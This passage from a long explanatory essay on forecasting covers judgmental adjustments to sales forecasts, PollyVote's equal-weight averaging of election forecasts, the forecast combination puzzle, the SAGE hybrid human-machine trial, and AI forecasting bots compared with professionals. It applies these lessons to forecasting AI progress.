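Tests on later data gave mostly similar results. Halving the manufacturers' upward changes cut the median error from 21.7% to 18.1%, compared with 21.0% for the software alone. Halving the retailer's downward changes lost about a third of the planners' improvement in mean error. A company that halves all changes, both upward and downward, therefore discards some of its planners' best information.

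### What later studies found

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), the largest follow-up, pools about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. It confirms that upward changes are more likely to make forecasts worse and that downward ones usually help, especially when they are large. But adjustments improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. It also found little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead, which weakens the usual argument for letting people change the forecast.

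Economists have a somewhat better record of adjusting forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared macroeconomic forecasts before and after forecasters adjusted them, and the adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

Participants in the experiments in *Use and misuse of information* (2016), however, underestimated how much promotions would raise sales. They had seen the average increase from past promotions, but assorted details about the products distracted them from it. Upward bias in companies may therefore come partly from incentives and enthusiastic colleagues, rather than from a general habit of overestimating special events.

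A more accurate forecast doesn't always raise profit, and planners may know which products matter. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found that letting merchants at a chain of spare-parts shops change the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average. According to the study's web appendix, which covers 17,476 products, the gains came almost entirely from the 30% of products with the highest gross margins. The appendix's figures also imply a best k of about 0.87, so the merchants' changes were good enough not to need halving. In an earlier experiment at an automobile spare-parts retailer, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants' changes lowered profit overall, except for products whose sales were still in their growth stage.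 Past sales are probably a poorer guide to future sales of such products.

Companies are also starting to automate the adjustments. The system in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lets an AI agent revise a statistical forecast only through a limited set of actions backed by evidence. *JudgeCast* (2026) reports that another automated system still made familiar mistakes. It sometimes adjusted forecasts in the wrong direction or changed ones that were already nearly right, usually because a pattern from similar past periods failed to repeat.

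### Remedies

Forbidding small changes did not fix the problem in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011), which tested the idea on 130 business students. Each student forecast 41 months of simulated sales, of which nine had a promotion and seven had only rumours or managers' hunches. One group could adjust freely, the software blocked small changes by a second group, and a third got advice to adjust only for promotions. The table gives the mean error against underlying demand, without the random noise.

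| Type of month | Software alone | Free to adjust | Small changes blocked | Advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumour | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |

Students whose changes were blocked for being too small often made bigger ones to get around the limit. In rumour months they did so two thirds of the time, and 79% of those bigger changes made the forecast worse. The limit also discouraged some students from adjusting for promotions at all. The advice was sound, but when it was to leave a forecast alone, students overrode it 77% of the time.

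*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) describes an experiment in which people made better use of statistical forecasts, and were more accurate, when they had to record a reason for each change. They made fewer unnecessary changes without making fewer useful ones. Requiring them to explicitly request a change also helped.

Companies rarely keep proper records of why they adjust forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin (2021) report in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* that nearly 64% of forecasters in one survey said they documented their reasons. But in the four companies, many notes were in unintelligible shorthand, and nobody had sorted them into categories that planners could search later.

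A company that keeps good records can also correct its planners' forecasts automatically. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, describes work by Brau and colleagues in which a person adjusts the forecast and software then removes that person's usual bias. This worked better than adjustment without the correction in the laboratory and in most field tests. In the 2025 analysis of six studies, correcting for bias also improved the planners' forecasts.

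Planners could also estimate an event's probability and its effect separately. If a supermarket has a 50% chance of running a promotion that would add 100 units, the expected increase is 50, and a forecast of 600 becomes 650. A planner who is sure of a promotion worth 50 units would also write 650, but the two forecasts need different checks. The first planner should ask how often such promotions go ahead, and the second how much they usually add to sales. Fildes and colleagues recommend breaking market information into its separate sources, partly to avoid double counting, but they didn't test this recommendation. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) reviews two case studies in which a structured way of adding managers' judgment beat both unaided adjustment and the statistical forecast. These studies are the nearest evidence, but neither isolates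 the benefit of separating probability from effect.

### Adjusting an AI trend

People who forecast AI progress can safely borrow the rule that sales planners should adjust a statistical forecast only for a specific event that the data don't contain. In the student experiment, when students could adjust forecasts freely, their changes cut the error by a quarter if a promotion was coming and made the forecast worse in every other kind of month. A signed export rule is like a promotion, so it could justify adjusting a benchmark trend, but unease about a fast doubling time could not.

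The preference for downward changes doesn't carry over to AI forecasting. It reflects the hopes and incentives of people who sell things, whereas an AI forecaster may have reasons to want either fast or slow progress. It makes more sense to be suspicious of any change that moves the forecast towards what the forecaster or their employer wants to be true.

The two kinds of forecast also differ in what counts as a small change. The planners were forecasting one period ahead, whereas the effect of changing a growth rate compounds. Even lengthening the time horizon's doubling time slightly, from 3.6 months to 4, lowers the forecast by 21% after one year and by 37% after two.

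The half-and-half rule is harder to apply to AI because most experts have already seen METR's chart. Averaging their forecasts with the trend would mostly shrink their adjustments, and nobody knows whether k should be 0.3 or 1. A manufacturer can estimate k because it gets monthly results for hundreds of products, although only 44% of forecasters in the survey said they checked whether their adjustments had helped. Someone who adjusts an AI forecast for a blockade of Taiwan may never get a result to check. Quarterly forecasts of chip deliveries or data-centre spending would give AI forecasters some of that feedback, if they recorded both the trend's forecast and their own before the results came in.

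## Averaging polls, models, markets and experts in US elections

Sales planners start from the software's forecast, but averaging can achieve more when people and models forecast the same quantity from different information. They do so before every US presidential election, when pollsters ask people how they will vote, economists fit equations to growth figures, traders bet on the result and political scientists give their opinions.

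PollyVote, a research project that J. Scott Armstrong, Alfred Cuzán and Randall Jones founded in 2004, averages these forecasts. It predicts the two-party popular vote, which is each main candidate's share of their combined votes.

### Averaging in two steps

PollyVote averages the forecasts within each kind of method, then averages the results across methods. All weights are equal at both steps. With M methods and N_m forecasts from method m, the combined forecast is

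F = (1/M) × Σ_m [(1/N_m) × Σ_i f_mi].

Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts*, explain that averaging all forecasts together would give too much weight to methods that produce many of them. In 2016, PollyVote had 18 econometric models but only one prediction market that forecast vote shares. The 18 models together counted for a sixth of the final figure, the same as the market alone.

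Every forecast in the average has to be a vote share. Most prediction markets give the probability that a candidate will win, so PollyVote couldn't use them for its 2016 popular vote forecast. It did use citizen forecasts, which are surveys asking people who they expect to win, after converting the answers into vote shares with a regression on past elections.

The average also depends on how methods are grouped. In 2016, markets, experts and citizen forecasts were three of the six methods, so people's expectations made up half of the average. According to *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004*, PollyVote later merged these three into one group to avoid giving expectations too much weight. It also added naive forecasts, such as a 50–50 split. Since 2020, its four groups have been polls, expectations, models and naive forecasts.

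### The record up to 2020

The table shows the average error over the last 100 days before each election, in percentage points of the two-party vote. Index models score the candidates on things such as leadership and their handling of issues.

| Method | 1992–2012 | 2016 | 1992–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Econometric models | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Prediction market | 1.3 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
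| Index models (since 2008) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Experts (since 2004) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Citizen forecasts | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| PollyVote | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

PollyVote's lead over polls and econometric models is large, but its lead over citizen forecasts is only 0.1 points across seven elections, which could easily be luck. The project's own researchers reconstructed the figures for 1992 to 2000 afterwards, and they added citizen forecasts after finding that these would have improved the earlier results.

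In 2016, Hillary Clinton won 51.1% of the two-party vote. PollyVote correctly predicted that she would win the popular vote, but it overestimated her share and, like other forecasts, did not anticipate Donald Trump's victory in the Electoral College. Its error was only a little smaller than the 2.3 points of the typical method, because there was little bracketing. As *Combining forecasts* (2014) explains, bracketing occurs when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that their errors partly cancel. For N forecasts f_i and an outcome A,

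|average of f_i − A| ≤ average of |f_i − A|,

and the two sides are equal when every forecast misses in the same direction. An average can therefore never do worse than the typical forecast in it, but it can do no better. Five of the six methods in 2016 overestimated Clinton's share, as did 75 of the 77 individual expert forecasts. Only the econometric models were too low.

*Embrace the differences* (Graefe, 2023) found that the revised method's error averaged 0.8 points over the five elections from 2004 to 2020, lower than that of any component and 8% lower than the original method's. Since the original method missed by 1.9 points in 2016, its errors in the other four elections must have averaged only about 0.6 points. Only the 2020 election took place after the revision, so the four earlier elections are a weaker test of the revised method.

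### The miss in 2024

Four weeks before the 2024 election, Graefe predicted in *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* that Kamala Harris would win 50.8% of the two-party vote. She received 49.19%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*.

| Group | Forecast for Harris | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 51.5% | +2.3 |
| Expectations | 51.2% | +2.0 |
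| Models | 50.4% | +1.2 |
| Naive forecasts | 49.9% | +0.7 |
| PollyVote | 50.8% | +1.6 |

All four groups overestimated Harris, so their average was no more accurate than the typical group. PollyVote put her chances at 65% for the popular vote and 56% for the Electoral College, and she lost both. The naive forecasts, which use almost no information about the campaign, were the most accurate group.

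Some of the information that PollyVote averaged correctly suggested that Harris would lose. Citizen forecasts gave her 49.5%, but the expectations group also included experts at 52.0% and markets at 52.2%. Graefe noticed that poll-based forecasts favored Harris more than the others did, and warned that the polls might be overestimating her lead. Because the weights were fixed and equal, he could not act on the warning, but he also could not choose weights to suit his own view of the race. To prevent such choices, Graefe and colleagues insist that forecasters fix the procedure before the forecasts come in.

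The polls shared an error that averaging could not remove. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from the main American association of survey researchers, examined 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign. On average, these polls missed the margin between the two parties by 3.3 points and overstated the Democratic margin by 2.7 points. At 5 p.m. on election day, AP VoteCast, a large survey of voters, still projected a 2-point lead for Harris, but Trump finished 1.5 points ahead in the final count, according to AP-NORC's *AP VoteCast 2024 Summary Report* (2025).

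The 2024 polls agreed with each other unusually closely, and some observers suspected that pollsters were adjusting their results to match their competitors'. AAPOR found no evidence of that. A more likely cause is that more pollsters were using political variables, such as how people had voted before, to select and weight their samples. Close agreement can therefore come from similar methods, so it doesn't show that the polls are right.

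A forecaster also could not safely have subtracted a fixed amount from the Democrats' polling margins. Polls overstated those margins by 3.1 points in 2016 and 4.6 in 2020, but by only 0.1 in the 2018 midterms. In 2022 they overstated the Republicans' margins by 0.6 points. Since the 1930s, polls have underestimated each party about equally often.

### How correlated errors limit an average

The size of the gain from averaging depends on the correlation between the forecasts' errors, r. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when, for equally accurate forecasts, they are always the same. Take two unbiased forecasts, meaning that they are neither too high nor too low on average, whose errors both have variance σ². The average has error variance

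(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²) / 4 = σ² × (1 + r)/2.

With r = 0.2, the average has 60% of a single forecast's variance and a 23% smaller typical error. With r = 0.9, it has 95% of the variance, and its typical error is only 2.5% smaller.

For n equally accurate forecasts, each pair with correlation r, the variance is σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]. More forecasts shrink the second part but leave the first untouched:

| Number of forecasts | Variance left if r = 0.2 | Variance left if r = 0.9 |
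|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | 40% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 90% |

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about as much as 1.1 independent forecasts. Two forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than any number of forecasts with a correlation of 0.9.

Experts often add less to a combined forecast than their knowledge suggests, because they have already read the polls. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) compared 452 expert forecasts with the polling average on the same day. The experts correctly guessed whether the polls were too high or too low 62% of the time, but the typical expert's error was 7% larger than the polls'. Adding a forecast based on fundamentals (the economic and political conditions behind an election) to the experts and polls reduced the error, because the experts hadn't made enough use of that information.

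### Optimal weights and equal weights

If one forecast is more accurate than another, it seems natural to give it more weight. Two economists, Bates and Granger, worked out the best weights in 1969. For unbiased forecasts with error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the first should get the weight

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

and the second should get 1 − w₁. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 and 3 points. With r = 0.2, the better forecast gets 74% of the weight, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.81 points, compared with 1.96 for equal weights. The better forecast alone has 2.

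With r = 0.9, the formula gives the better forecast a weight of 1.64 and the worse one −0.64. The worse forecast is then useful only for estimating the error the two share. Equal weights give a standard deviation of 2.44 points, so ignoring the worse forecast would be better than averaging the two equally. But if the true correlation were 0.8, the best weight for the better forecast would be 1.24. A modest error in r changes the weights a lot, and a forecaster with few past cases can't estimate r well.

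Even without correlation, estimated weights can be worse than equal ones. Suppose a forecaster watches two forecasts over five elections and weights each in inverse proportion to its mean squared error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected error variances are as follows, with the first forecast's own variance set to 1:

| Typical error of the second forecast | Equal weights | True best weights | Weights estimated from five elections |
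|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 20% larger | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Twice as large | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

In the first row, luck over five elections makes one forecast look better than the other, and weighting it more heavily for that reason raises the variance. With n past elections, the increase is a fraction 1/(n + 1), or 17% here. In the second row, the first forecast really is better, but knowing exactly how much better would reduce the variance by only about 3%, while estimating it from five elections raises the variance by 13%. The estimated weights would need about 30 elections, or 120 years of presidential contests, to do as well as equal weights. The difference is large enough to learn from so few elections only in the third row.

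The 2016 election shows the same problem with real forecasts. If PollyVote had set weights this way from its 1992–2012 errors, the prediction market's weight would have risen from 17% to 23%, and the econometric models' weight would have fallen to 6%. In 2016 the market had its worst year, and the econometric models were the only method to underestimate Clinton's share. Based on the rounded average errors, the performance-weighted forecast would have overestimated her share by 2.3 points, compared with 1.8 for equal weights. Graefe and colleagues also cite a study of six econometric models over ten elections, in which the models that did well in one election tended to do badly in the next.

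### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have found the same thing with far more data. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast economic growth using up to 73 predictors per country over four decades. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a simple model that used only past growth. Combinations of them often did better than that model, and the most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, gave the least weight to each forecast's recent performance. Simple averages keep beating weights that should be better in theory, which Stock and Watson called the forecast combination puzzle.

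Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the frequent success of simple averages over weighted combinations to error in estimating the weights. They support this with simulations and a re-examination of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They also support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecast errors when setting weights. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) adds that estimated weights can make a combination biased even when every forecast in it is unbiased.

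Equal weights aren't always best, though, and a failure to beat them can be hard to interpret. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated a case in which the best weights were 25% and 75%. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time. They argue that the puzzle disappears if researchers estimate the weights and the models' own parameters together, instead of fitting the models first. This requires access to the models, so it wouldn't help someone combining experts' opinions.

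Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than 50 years of this research in *Forecast combinations*. They recommend simple averages when the history is short, or when the process being forecast may change and make old weights misleading. Unequal weights do better when there is plenty of data. In the M4 competition, which had 100,000 data series, the runner-up used a program that had learned from many series which methods suit which kind of data. An equal-weight combination still came third on the yearly series.

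Including a bad forecast can also make an average worse. When two forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, their equal-weight average beats the better one alone only if the other's typical error is no more than about 5% larger. With a correlation of 0.2, the other's error can be up to 54% larger. So forecasters can accept a less accurate source if it adds new information, but a source that mostly repeats what they already have should be nearly as accurate as the better one.

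### Several AI benchmarks, one source

AI benchmark trends resemble polls that use the same weighting variables. METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and FrontierMath scores all measure largely the same models, which companies trained on the same growing supply of compute. If compute growth slows or someone invents a better training method, all three trends will change together, just as an error in the AI Futures Project's simulation would affect all three of its anchors.

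Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of these trends are correlated over several years. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.9, and that a forecaster converts three trends into forecasts of the time horizon. A fourth forecast comes from an analyst who studies chip orders, export rules and company finances and hasn't looked at the trends. If all four are equally accurate and the analyst's errors are unrelated to the rest, the error variances are:

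| Forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One trend | 1.00 |
| Average of three trends | 0.93 |
| Average of all four forecasts | 0.59 |
| Average of the trends, averaged with the analyst's forecast | 0.48 |

Adding two more trends barely reduces the variance, while adding the analyst's forecast cuts it by about half if the forecasts are averaged in PollyVote's two steps. Even if the analyst's typical error were 50% larger than a trend's, the two-step average would have a variance of 0.80, still lower than that of the trends alone. These figures are optimistic because a real analyst would probably have seen METR's chart, and chip orders also affect the trends.

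Equal weights for the two groups are a sensible default in AI because there are so few past forecasts to learn from. Sea-level researchers, who face a similar shortage, score experts on test questions instead. A forecaster should average time horizons on the logarithmic scale, where they grow in a straight line and errors are more likely to be similar in size. Forecasts of 100 and 400 hours then combine to 200 hours rather than 250.

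The analyst's forecast can enter the average only because it is a forecast of the time horizon. The probability of a war is not, and averaging it with a trend would produce nonsense. Suppose the trend gives a 90% chance that the horizon will pass 200 hours by November 2027 if nobody blockades Taiwan, and a geopolitical forecaster gives an 8% chance of a blockade before then. The average of 90% and 8% is 49%, which isn't the probability of anything. The forecaster needs one more judgment, the chance of passing 200 hours if there is a blockade. If that is 30%, the answer is

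0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 30% = 85%.

The 8% is a weight here too, but it measures how likely the blockade is, not how much the forecaster trusts a source. The difference also affects how wide the final distribution should be. Wang and colleagues give the variance of a mixture of distributions with means μ_i, variances σ_i² and weights w_i as

Σ w_i σ_i² + Σ w_i (μ_i − μ)²,

where μ is the overall mean. The second term grows as the distributions move apart. For war and peace that is correct, since the outcome really could fall in either place. When two well-calibrated sources disagree about the same question, however, mixing their distributions with equal weights tends to exaggerate the uncertainty. The extra width can still be useful if the sources are overconfident, as experts often are.

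PollyVote's method does work for estimating the 8% itself. If one geopolitical forecaster gives a blockade a 4% chance and another gives 12%, both are answering the same question, so someone without good data on either one's past accuracy can average the two estimates.

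## SAGE: pooling human and machine forecasts of world events

People who forecast hundreds of events within a year quickly build up records of their accuracy. SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a system led by researchers at the University of Southern California, used these records to weight people's forecasts and combined them with forecasts from statistical models.

### The 2019 trial

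*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of SAGE that ran from April to November 2019. IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, organized the trial to test whether statistical models could improve on crowds of human forecasters. The 398 questions stayed open for 87 days on average and covered politics, conflict, disease, finance and science. One asked for the price of petrol in Nairobi that November. On each question, forecasters divided 100% probability among two to five possible answers and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

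The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and the most accurate won prizes. The SAGE team randomly assigned 547 of them to three conditions, and IARPA's evaluators ran a separate control group.

| Condition | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 190 | News articles and charts of past values |
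| Model forecasts | 158 | The same, plus a statistical model's forecast |
| Adjustable models | 199 | The same, plus controls for changing the model or its forecast |
| Control | 538 | No charts or model forecasts |

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. The control group also used a different website, which could explain some of the differences between it and the SAGE groups.

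### The pooling rule

SAGE's most accurate method combined the forecasts on each question in four steps:

1. It kept the most recent 40% of the human forecasts and gave the older ones among them less weight.
2. It gave more weight to people with better accuracy records, people who often updated their forecasts in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers.
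3. It averaged the forecasts and moved the average towards or away from the extremes of 0% and 100%.
4. It added the statistical model's forecast with the weight of several average forecasters: eight on time-series questions, and four on other questions, for which the models were cruder.

For example, say 50 people have answered a yes-or-no question about the petrol price. SAGE keeps the latest 20 forecasts, which here are all about equally recent. Five come from skilled people, who say 80% and get a weight of 1.5 each. Ten average forecasters say 65% and get a weight of 1, and five weak ones say 40% and get 0.5. The plain average is 62.5%, but the weighted average is 67.5%. A slight push away from 50% raises that to 70.6%. If the statistical model gives 85%, the final forecast is

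(20 × 70.6% + 8 × 85%) / 28 = 74.7%.

The model supplies 8 of the 28 units of weight. If the 70.6% had come from only four average forecasters, the model would supply 8 of 12 units and the final forecast would be 80.2%. The rule therefore relies most on the model when few people have answered or when those who have are unskilled. SAGE initially set the model's weight in proportion to the whole crowd's, for example at a quarter of it.

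### Extremizing

The third step can involve extremizing, or moving a pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. This makes sense when forecasters have different information. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%. Each then finds separate evidence that makes the event three times as likely to happen as not, so each says 75%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get nine to one, or 90%. The average of the two forecasts is still 75%, which is too cautious.

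A common formula for extremizing a probability p is

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

An exponent a above 1 moves p away from 50%, and one below 1 moves it closer. With a = 2, the average of 75% becomes 90%, as it should. The petrol example used a = 1.2, which raised the forecast from 67.5% to 70.6%.

But if both forecasters have read the same article, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and 75% is already right. Extremizing to 90% would raise the expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.210. The right exponent therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share, which is hard to know in advance.

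At the start of the season, SAGE's best method pulled the pooled forecasts towards the middle, and by the end it pushed them only slightly towards the extremes. In hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues found that their best way of pooling human forecasts differed from the others by extremizing less.

### Where the improvement came from

The best official SAGE method had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control method's 0.3398. These scores are on the doubled scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Each side could enter 40 official methods, so both scores are probably a little better than a method chosen in advance would have achieved.

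The SAGE team then reran the forecasts to see which parts of the system had produced the gain of 0.033:

| Forecasts in the pool | Gain over the best control method | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, pooled by SAGE's rule | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE groups' forecasts, pooled by SAGE's rule | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same forecasts plus the statistical models | 0.033 | 100% |

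About two thirds of the gain appeared when SAGE's 547 forecasters joined the control group's 538. The main result therefore compares 1,085 people with 538, so part of the advantage may come from the larger crowd. But the 97% doesn't reflect human judgment alone, because many of the SAGE forecasters had seen a model's forecast before making their own.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the models' contribution more directly using the questions their strongest model covered. Pooled forecasts from people who had seen model forecasts were 6% more accurate than those from people who hadn't. Adding the models to the pool improved accuracy by another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

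The second effect is surprisingly small, given that the best model and the human crowd did well on different questions. Their scores correlated at only 0.3 across questions, and averaging usually helps when errors are weakly related, as the election forecasts showed. But the models also made a few terrible forecasts, and nobody could reliably tell beforehand which questions they would get right. A program trained to predict when a model would beat the crowd scored 0.60, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

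Models helped more when human forecasts were scarce. When the SAGE team randomly removed forecasters from the pool, accuracy fell less if the pool included models. This matters for AI forecasting because a question about chip supply, for example, may have only a few qualified forecasters.

Managing the forecasters helped about as much as showing them model forecasts. In a simulation, the team repeatedly dropped the worst performers and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. This improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.375 while using only 38% of the original forecasts. In a separate experiment, people who took a half-hour training course were about half a standard deviation more accurate than those who had only read popular articles about forecasting.

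### Who benefited from the models

The next table compares individual forecasters' scores, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are better, and the last column gives the score that the best quarter of forecasters matched or beat.

| Condition | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Model forecasts | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
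| Adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Typical forecasters did worse in all three SAGE groups than in the control group. Skilled forecasters who could see model forecasts were the only ones to beat their counterparts in the control group. Their advantage was largest on questions with charts, where they scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control group (lower is better).

A benefit limited to skilled people can still improve the pooled forecast, because SAGE gives those people the most weight. But this limit also means that showing everyone a trend line is not enough, because forecasters need to know when to depart from it. Many of the sales planners also found this difficult.

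SAGE let forecasters adjust its models because people tend to lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and earlier experiments had found that they accept its advice more readily if they can modify it. In the trial, forecasters hardly ever adjusted the models.

### Why simple models won

The most accurate statistical model averaged the forecasts of two standard methods: exponential smoothing, which CSET also used as its baseline, and ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. This average slightly outperformed the method that came second in the M4 competition and clearly outperformed a neural network.

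The competition's rules favored simple models. Forecasts had to be automatic, and the team could fix bugs but not tune a model by hand for a particular question. New data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before the questions that used them. Simple models work reasonably well on unfamiliar series because they have fewer settings to estimate and so need less data than complex ones.

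The team also had 28 candidate models and few resolved questions to compare them on. Scores varied so much between questions that the ranking became stable only late in the season. The shortage of results also limited complex ways of pooling the forecasts, much as it limited estimated weights in the election forecasts. The outcome might have been different if the team had had months to tune a model to one stable dataset.

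Bad data caused more of the worst forecasts than bad models did. Some sources, such as the OECD, revise past values when they publish new ones, and technical faults corrupted some counts of violent events. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that they should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully. Forecasts that extend METR's trend need the same care, since METR changed its task suite twice in 2026.

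### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same competition to test a much simpler rule, unrelated to scenario trees. A person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, that answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides.

If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

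h × m + h² × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × m × h.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong but both people are right, and in the third, the first person is wrong but the machine and the second person are right. With h = 70% and m = 80%, the rule does better than either people or the machine alone:

| Method | Accuracy | Average number of people needed |
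|---|---|---|
| One person | 70.0% | 1 |
| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Machine alone | 80.0% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 1.38 |

(The majority vote needs a third person only if the first two disagree.) This advantage disappears if the machine is much more accurate than the people. If people are 70% accurate, the machine alone is more accurate than the tree once its own accuracy passes about 84%. Correlated errors also shrink the range in which the combination does better.

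Berger and colleagues tested the tree on 52 yes-or-no questions from SAGE's trial, using 1,055 forecasts by 111 people who hadn't seen any model output. The tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than a majority vote of 15 people. The people agreed with each other much more than with the machine, so adding more of them brought in little new information. However, SAGE's best statistical model was more accurate than the tree, so involving people made the answers worse.

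In the original study, by contrast, the best pooled human forecast was slightly more accurate than the same model. The two studies used different questions, and the original one weighted people by skill. They also scored forecasts differently. An extreme forecast that turns out wrong worsens a Brier score a lot, but it counts as one mistake when researchers convert every probability to yes or no.

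That conversion also makes the rule unsuitable for the political side of an AI forecast. The rule would turn an 8% chance of a blockade into a "no", but a scenario tree requires the 8%. The tiebreak is still worth borrowing. Forecasters could get a cheap machine forecast for every question and save scarce experts for questions where the first human forecast differs from it.

### AI systems and professional forecasters

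SAGE's models mostly extrapolated from past numbers, while people interpreted the news. AI systems can now do both. A typical forecasting bot searches for recent news and passes it to a language model. Metaculus tells the models in its own bots to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to each outcome before they give a probability.

Metaculus has compared teams of bots with teams of its professional forecasters since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each tournament. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

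| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won clearly in three of the first four tournaments, but the gaps in 2026 were small enough to be luck. Individual human professionals still took the top four places in the summer, and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

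In Metaculus's breakdown of the spring results, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions and ahead on numerical ones, though only 21 questions were numerical.

Other comparisons also put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One of them ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

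Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that the two are equally accurate. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow them even when the market overreacts to news. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but independent evidence supports part of its concern. *The copier line* compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the market prices they had been shown. The prices were more accurate than 442 of the forecasters, and none demonstrably beat the prices.

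An AI system can therefore match superforecasters on market questions while adding little information beyond the market price, so averaging its forecast with that price would mostly count the market's information twice.

### Pooling AI forecasts

AI forecasts are cheap enough to collect by the hundred, but a larger pool isn't necessarily better. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus weights every member of a team equally, so weaker bots get most of the weight in a large team. SAGE's rule would reduce their weight as their records accumulated.

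Bots are also likely to make similar mistakes, since many use the same few language models and search the same news. The developer of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament added xAI's Grok to the bot's models because Grok's forecasts correlated weakly with the others'. The likelihood of shared mistakes also makes extremizing an average of AI forecasts less justified than extremizing an average of forecasts from people with separate information. Bot makers have had more success with the opposite approach, limiting how close forecasts can get to 0% or 100%. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, this limit was the feature that best separated the more successful prize-winning bots from the rest in the autumn of 2025.

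The 2026 results are a good reason to include the best AI systems when pooling forecasts of political risks. If an AI system and a professional are about equally accurate, their forecasts can start with equal weights.

### Conditional questions and questions about AI

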